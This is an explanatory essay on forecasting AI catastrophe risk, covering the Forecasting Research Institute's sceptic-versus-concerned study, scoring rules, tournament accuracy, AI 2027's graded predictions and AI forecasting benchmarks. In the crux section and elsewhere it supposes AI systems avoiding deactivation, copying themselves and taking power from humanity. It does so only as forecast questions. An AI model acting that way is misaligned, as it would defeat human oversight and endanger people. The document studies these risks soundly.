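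The participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 under a narrow definition. The definition covered human extinction and any collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. It excluded a scenario in which an AI took all power from humanity but left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous, which many people would include in their p(doom).

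| Group | Median before | Range before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Some writers therefore quote the study's medians as 25% and 0.1%, which were recorded before the discussions, and others as 20% and 0.12%, which were recorded after them. Both pairs are accurate. Lohn used the earlier pair for his triplets. The gap between the medians narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, and the ratio of the concerned group's median odds to the sceptical group's fell from about 330 to about 210.

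Arguments seem to have caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A fourth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which is partly a change of category. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

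The median of eleven people is the sixth-highest answer, so one person can shift it. One participant went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The institute also had no comparison group that answered twice without the discussions. LEAP's panellists changed many of their answers over nine months without being asked to debate, so some of the changes here may have happened even without the discussions.

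### Did they understand each other?

At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides. The sceptics had argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory counts for little without real examples. The concerned group listed much the same arguments for the sceptical side. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's views that alignment is technically hard, progress is fast, and competition makes developers careless.

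A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* would need many things to go right. Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith's six steps. The report illustrates this claim with only one participant's words, so the sceptics may have missed a minority opinion, but the claim is also the most direct answer to the sceptics' own first argument. Some participants on each side also said the other group had misunderstood them. The study is good evidence that participants were not simply ignorant of the opposing case, but weaker evidence that they all fully understood it.

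People in other fields who have tried adversarial collaboration rarely change sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. Some said they had learned under what conditions each theory worked. Experiments can help more than discussion. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe a dispute over whether members of a minority stand out to observers. The two camps' confidence converged once they saw the results of joint experiments. Nobody can run such an experiment on AI catastrophe, so the institute's participants looked for events by 2030 that might narrow their disagreement in a similar way.

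### Calculating what a question is worth

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and had participants spend about an hour on each of four. To rank the questions, it used a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. For a credence p, the uncertainty is

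H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This is zero when she is certain and highest at 50%. The value of a question is then

H(credence now) − [P(yes) × H(credence if yes) + P(no) × H(credence if no)]

One question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could, outside the laboratory, acquire resources, avoid deactivation, and devise effective ways to copy themselves without help. Rosenberg and colleagues give the answers of one concerned participant and one sceptic, under the aliases Yael and Blake respectively.

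| | Chance of a yes | Credence in catastrophe now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

With logarithms to base 10, Yael's uncertainty is 0.2337. A yes would raise it to 0.2671, because her credence would move closer to 50%, and a no would lower it to 0.2137. The average, weighted by the probabilities she gives each answer, is 0.2305, so the answer would reduce her uncertainty by about 0.0032 on average. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2337. The question is therefore about 1.4% as informative as the oracle, even though she expects the answer to move her credence by nearly five percentage points. For Blake, the figure is about 0.01%.

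A question can matter to one person without reducing the disagreement between two people, so the institute also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is the expected reduction in their disagreement. This depends on the probability of a yes, on which Yael and Blake differ. The institute multiplied their odds and took the square root, which gives a joint probability of 22.17%. The gap between them would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 after a no, so the expected gap is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now.

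Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap shrank by 1.2 percentage points, or 5.35%. The 5.35% comes from a logarithmic version of the measure, based on how much accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. They seem to have applied it to the gap in percentage points, where the direct calculation gives about 4.6%. "About 5%" is a fair summary of either figure.

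The choice of a joint chance matters more. If Yael is right that a yes has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own credence to move on average, for the reason Dorst gives, and Blake's hardly moves. If Blake is right that the chance is 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The predicted agreement therefore comes mostly from Blake, the sceptic, expecting the evidence to lower Yael's credence.

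### The best cruxes

The METR question was still the best one for reducing disagreement. The institute compared each sceptic with each concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The next best question, about AI that creates and deploys new AI software by itself, ranked first for seven pairs. The table gives the median answers to several questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not average out to the group's original credence.

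| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Catastrophe if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 15% | 32% / 23.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
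| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their credence in catastrophe | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

If METR found the three abilities, the median sceptic's probability would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the groups comes from the more likely case, in which METR finds nothing and the concerned group lowers its estimates a little. The concerned participants disagreed about what finding the abilities would mean. One would raise his estimate by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be closer than he had thought. Another would be slightly less worried because the testers would have caught the problem in time.

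Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were alignment researchers, including Soares and Nanda. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in those people's reasoning than a wish to conform, though they did not test the explanation. The alignment researchers' conclusions would not change the median sceptic's view at all. The question about them would probably widen the disagreement, because both groups expect the researchers to keep their present views, which would make the concerned participants more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

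Faster economic growth made no difference to the median member of either group, and neither did a law requiring tests before companies deploy AI. Arguments about next year's growth figures may therefore change neither side's mind about AI risk.

A credence as low as the sceptics' also limits how far they can expect the answer to any question to move them. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% credence already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Several surprising events together might move them further, but the institute did not ask about combinations. Better questions may also exist, and McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested one way to find them by having experts build diagrams of linked questions like the one Maya used.

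Most of the questions resolve only in 2030, but events of 2025 and 2026 already bear on some of them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) note that AI systems can now solve problems well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted, and have contributed new results in theoretical physics. By the participants' own account, such progress should change their views little. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if it did not.

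The incidents in cybersecurity tests that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in August 2026 are closer to the METR question, but they do not resolve it. A yes requires METR or a similar group to conclude that models have all three abilities, and METR's published judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1 that September was about automating research. A sceptic who had expected no such incidents by now could reasonably move part of the way towards the credence he said he would hold after a yes, but nobody has asked the 22 participants whether they have done so.

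### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on longer-range questions. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of three very bad outcomes within a thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned.

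Concerned and sceptical participants disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. A sceptic can thus accept that AI will surpass people at most mental work this century and still think it will take centuries more to gain control. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

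The thousand-year question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so the figures of 30% and 40% do not show which change brought the two groups closer. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant gave 32%. This wider definition of disaster raised the sceptics' figure tenfold but left a gap of 31 points, which suggests that the longer period explains much of the narrowing. It can't explain all of it, because the thousand-year list also included widespread misery without mass death.

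The two groups could therefore agree that AI is very dangerous in the long run and still disagree about what governments should do this decade. Several sceptics considered their own figures alarmingly high. One said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were far too high.

### Base rates, theory and the burden of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, so people would have time to notice dangers and respond. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived there. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

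The two sides are partly arguing about which reference class AI belongs to. The extinction of large mammals is a record of past cases, just as the slow spread of earlier technologies is, so this is less of a contrast between evidence and theory than it sounds. One concerned participant used a base rate and moved towards the sceptics, lowering his estimate after he learned more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

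Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary proposed that the burden of proof explains the difference in style. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence or a technology that killed everyone, so sceptics can simply point to history, while concerned people have to explain why the future will be different. On this account, the concerned group argues at length because of the position it is defending, and the length is little evidence of how its members normally think. Another reader replied that this doesn't make such arguments any more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He took their failure to persuade capable people with good forecasting records as strong evidence that these particular arguments are not good enough. He added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people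 in history.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes the sceptics are good judges of this particular question. Their track records come mostly from forecasting geopolitical events up to two years ahead. As with Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions, the burden of proof determines who has to produce an argument but doesn't establish who is right.

All these explanations rest on 22 people whom the institute selected because they disagreed and could do so politely. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants had links to researchers who already took AI risk seriously. A preference for base rates might be a result of forecasting training rather than a cause of scepticism about AI. The sceptics also spent more time on each question and met more of their deadlines. Early reviewers of the report wondered whether the concerned group was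 more open to new experiences. With eleven people on each side, nobody can separate the effects of personality, profession and social circle. The institute suggests running the same exercise on an unrelated controversy, which would show whether people who trust long arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects.

### A public event at Harvard

A one-hour event in March 2026 changed the views of people new to the subject much more than eight weeks of discussion had changed the views of the sceptics. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human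 writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They answered AI Impacts' question about extinction or a similar loss of human power, with the added assumption that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges rather than writing a number, and each range had a verbal label, such as "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)". The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

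| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had heard only a little. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares the probability of that result if each of these people had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up with its probability if up and down were equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that the audience's answers tended to rise, but it is not evidence about AI or about whether the rise was justified.

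These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and they began with a median about ten times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The assumption of unimpeded development may explain part of that difference. Some may have given higher answers after the talk because they felt the speaker expected it, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker, Soares, was also an author of the study, which makes an independent repetition more valuable. The answer ranges were also too wide to show a change as small as that of the institute's sceptics, since 0.10% and 0.12% are both in the range "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)".

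Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It may be, but a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident of a falsehood. Before the event, people's answers did not vary significantly with their knowledge of the subject. Afterwards, those who knew least tended to give the highest answers. If newcomers and experts started from the same place and moved in opposite directions, they can't both have moved towards the truth. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the drop in their average may be due to chance. A fairer test would have an equally able sceptic address a similar audience. If newcomers then lowered their answers by 12 points, the change in their answers would depend mainly on who was speaking.

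When the correct answers are already known, researchers can check whether arguments make people's beliefs more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4% to 10% more accurate after a debate between AI systems than after advice from a single AI system, and even those who began with mistaken, sceptical views became somewhat more accurate. The Harvard event had one advocate and a moderator who raised objections, so it falls somewhere between those two formats. But Kestin and Soares had no correct answers to score their audience against.

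## How forecasts about AI have scored

Researchers can score a forecast if it answers an operationalised question, one with a stated event, a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Kent's question about Yugoslavia nearly qualifies, since it asked about an attack during 1951. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. No attack came, so the Board member who said 20% scores 0.04, Kent scores about 0.42 for his 65%, and the member who said 80% scores 0.64.

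### Calibration and scoring rules

A single forecast can score well or badly by luck, so researchers look at many forecasts together. One measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them will happen.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose Maya and Tom forecast which of 100 milestones AI developers will reach next year, and the developers reach 20. Tom knows only that developers reach about one in five such milestones, so he says 20% every time. Maya gives 90% to 20 of the milestones, of which 18 happen, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Maya's forecasts would help a government decide which milestones to prepare for. The Brier score reflects this difference.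 Maya's average is about 0.04, which is better than Tom's 0.16.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can expect the lowest (best) score when they report their actual credence. Someone with a credence of 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse scores are more negative. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most on small probabilities, which matter a great deal in arguments about AI. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it 2% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −3.9 and −6.9. The gap of 3 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is 20, so an onlooker who had trusted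 them equally should now favour the first person by 20 to 1. Someone who had said 0% would score minus infinity, which no later success could offset.

### What forecasters lose by rounding to words

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used these scores to measure how much accuracy forecasters would lose if they replaced numbers with words. They analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, in the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. The 380 questions were about world politics, for example whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

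Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast probability with the midpoint of the band it fell in, then rescored the forecasts. With three bands, which they compare to low, moderate and high confidence, forecasts of 70%, 80% and 95% all become 83%. With two bands, which they compare to phrases like "we judge", everything above 50% becomes 75%.

| Group | Average Brier score with numbers | Increase with the US intelligence scale | With seven equal bands | With three bands | With two bands |
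|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6% | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 2% | 12% | 31% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are huge partly because their scores were already close to zero. If a superforecaster says 1% and the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.0001. Rounding to three bands changes her forecast to 17% and her score to 0.028, which is still good but nearly 300 times as high. The superforecasters' median loss across questions was smaller, at 55% for three bands and 142% for two.

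Rounding forecasts to the official American scale reduced their accuracy far less than rounding them to seven equal bands, because the lowest of the American scale's seven bands stops at 5%. The superforecaster's 1% would become about 3% on the American scale, but 7% with seven equal bands.

Precision did not always help at the extremes. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts closest to 0% and 100% into seven equal bands, the median Brier score for all forecasters improved by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%, evidently because many people had been overconfident. The superforecasters' extreme forecasts got worse when rounded. So a critic who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% gives more information than one who calls it "very unlikely" only if he can tell such a risk apart from one of 1% or 3%.

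Kent had divided his colleagues into "mathematicians" and "poets", but the tournament's results offer little support for an analyst who refuses to give numbers because she considers herself a poet. Once Friedman and colleagues controlled for accuracy, education and scores on tests of numerical skill did not predict who could make fine distinctions, but practice and an hour's training in probability did. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven levels of likelihood, four more than the American scale has.

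Nobody in the study forecast in words, so it measures the information lost by rounding but not the misunderstandings that words also cause. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, while most predictions about AI look much further ahead.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The XPT's questions covered longer periods. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved, meaning the organisers could determine what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the accuracy report that followed in September 2025.

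Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a correct forecast about AI is better evidence of skill if extending the trend would have given a different answer.

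Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the group to the top sixth. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat predicting no change, but no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend. People who disagree could therefore gain more from averaging their forecasts than from working out which is best. But averaging works because people's errors partly cancel, and on AI nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

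Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four questions. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
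| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

In July 2025 OpenAI staff announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of the 42 points at that year's Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal. The programmer Simon Willison collected their posts on his weblog. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both very poor. Their logarithmic scores are −3.8 and −2.5. If no AI had reached gold by then, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better than the experts, with a Brier score of 0.0005 against 0.007.

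One such miss proves little, since about one in 43 events given a 2.3% probability should happen, but four misses are harder to attribute to chance. The likelihood ratio in the last column measures how strongly each outcome favours the experts. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who had trusted the groups equally beforehand should now favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1.

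The questions are not independent. The same companies' language models produced all four results, and a model that gets better at competition mathematics will probably do better on both MATH and the Olympiad. If anyone who foresaw the Olympiad gold would also have foreseen the other three results, the probability of all four is the probability of the gold, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts' advantage then shrinks from a factor of 65 to less than 4. The institute's summary gives no joint probabilities for the four results, so the right figure is uncertain, but it is likely to be much nearer 4 than 65, because one mistake about the general pace of progress could explain all the misses.

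The experts' advantage also disappears on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

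In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have been more hopeful about technology in general, as people who work on a technology often are, and lucky that AI was the field that sped up. Two fields are too few to decide between these explanations.

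Forecasters underestimated AI progress outside this tournament too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The superforecasters, recruited through the company Hypermind, were the furthest off. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the combined forecast on Metaculus were the best calibrated.

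### Forecasts that were too slow and forecasts that were too fast

Some of LEAP's forecasts have also been too low. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel was surveyed in late 2025 about the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by at least one model. The experts' forecast was still far too low, but the gap between 14% and 33% amounts to only about three problems, fewer than the percentages suggest.

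In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record when the survey opened was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's median but not the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

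A record can only rise, so a forecast of its year-end level can prove too low on any day of the year but too high only at the deadline. Failed forecasts counted halfway through a year will therefore mostly be ones that were too low. Such cases don't by themselves show that forecasters always underestimate AI.

Forecasts for 2025 had a more mixed record when checked after the year ended. Respondents to one survey expected the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks, though its author doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result.

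Epoch AI also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The two forecasts need not go together. A person may expect machines to take decades to replace human workers because she thinks benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because she thinks high scores mean little. An unexpectedly high score is evidence against the first view but gives little reason to doubt the second.

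*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, made predictions specific enough for its authors to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the scenario described.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
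| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% comes from averaging within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

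The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the authors overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025 when they wrote the scenario. They have since lowered that estimate, and their figure for the end of 2025 is only about as high as their original figure for the start of the year. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders adds that revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

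The forecasters graded their own predictions, which calls for some caution, but they published every prediction and its result in a spreadsheet so that others could check. Their conclusion was also unflattering, since at 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, superintelligence would arrive a year or two late.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, made in 2021 about the five years to 2026, also erred in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate but lists some misses. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, though he had expected this in 2025, and the rise he predicted in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

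Several people confidently predicted much faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews dated claims and judges each one. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which the post rates mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 2025, but none did. McLau's claim was bolder than Musk's, but it is easier to score because it included a numerical probability, which gives it a Brier score of 0.36.

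### Forecasts that people have revised

When a forecaster changes her mind, her earlier forecast may look mistaken, but nobody can score the change until events show which forecast was closer. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, say their timelines got longer during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. LEAP's superforecasters moved the other way on a different question, raising their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on the ten-level scale.

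Metaculus's combined forecast for the arrival of general AI has moved years earlier since 2022. The movement shows that forecasters changed their minds, perhaps for good reasons, such as the Olympiad result. It does not prove that sceptics were wrong, although writers sometimes cite it as proof. The Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine also rose sharply, but the invasion then happened, so people could score the forecast at every stage. The 45% forecast from late January has a Brier score of about 0.30, and the 70% forecast from 11 February has a score of 0.09. Nobody can score a forecast arrival date for general AI until general AI arrives or the date passes.

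Dorst's argument implies that a long series of revisions in the same direction can still be a sign that forecasters reacted too slowly. If their combined date keeps moving earlier year after year, they probably did, though a few such moves can easily be chance.

### Vague predictions and public bets

Musk's prediction is hard to score because he didn't say how to measure whether an AI is smarter than a person. Systems in 2025 were far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so he could defend the prediction and his critics could mock it without either getting a fact wrong.

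A vague probability causes the same trouble as a vague event. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. Participants in a workshop described in *Vague verbiage in forecasting* put "fair chance" at anywhere from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. The invasion failed, so the chiefs' forecast scores 0.09 if the phrase meant 30% and 0.36 if it meant 60%. The phrase was vague enough that they could have claimed to be right whether the invasion succeeded or failed.

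*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* proposes scoring imprecise forecasts by inferring probabilities from their wording, and tries this on fourteen documents about politics. This is a reasonable way to judge the forecast a text conveyed to its readers, but it can't judge the author, who may have meant something else.

Forecasters have a reason to stay vague, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), because every added detail is another chance to be wrong. He still thinks specific scenarios are worth writing, even when each is unlikely. *AI 2027* was itself vague in places. It predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and Lifland and his coauthors counted this as correct. One reader had taken the word to mean every day or week, and would have given the prediction a B.

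Outsiders can sometimes make a vague forecast more precise. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a claim that events could prove false, and its author gives it about a 6% chance. He credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had also named milestones that would have let people check its reasoning before 2027.

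Both sides of a bet have to settle such details in advance. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a public bet on whether AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They had long argued about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden leaps, and this was a rare question on which their views led to different numbers. Yudkowsky put the probability of gold at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano calculated that someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if Christiano won. These figures imply that Christiano's credence was about 8%, since the ratio of their probabilities would then be 16/8, or 2, for gold and 92/84, or about 1.1, for no gold.

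The gold came in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won the bet. By Christiano's calculation, the result favored Yudkowsky by a factor of two, which is real but modest evidence. Christiano also thought it would be reasonable not to update much either way, because neither man had thought about the question carefully. Yudkowsky had also considered the gold unlikely, though less unlikely than Christiano had. At 16%, his Brier score is 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano.

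It did so cleanly, though, because they had fixed the event, the date and the numbers beforehand, so neither could say afterwards that he had expected the result all along. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100k that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could match his own competence at proving theorems in a proof assistant, a program for checking proofs. He was wrong, and his definition makes that hard to dispute.

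### AI systems as forecasters

People who distrust each other's forecasts might accept a machine's forecasts if they were accurate enough. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench, a standard test of how accurately AI systems forecast. It asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have read the answers.

In October 2025, the best AI system in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters did better, with 0.081. Ordinary members of the public had beaten every AI system a year earlier, but about 20 AI entries now ranked above them. The systems' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

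That projection has held up well so far. *The Copier Line*, an analysis that was online by August 2026, interprets the institute's newer results as closer to a tie than to a clear win for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* also describes AI forecasters as close to the best humans. It asks whether they will now level off, because there is a limit to how predictable the world is, or far surpass any human.

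Results elsewhere have favoured people somewhat more. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best model appeared to beat the site's ordinary users but did clearly worse than superforecasters. Metaculus also runs contests between AI systems and selected professionals, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the systems can't copy them. The professionals won all four quarterly rounds from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

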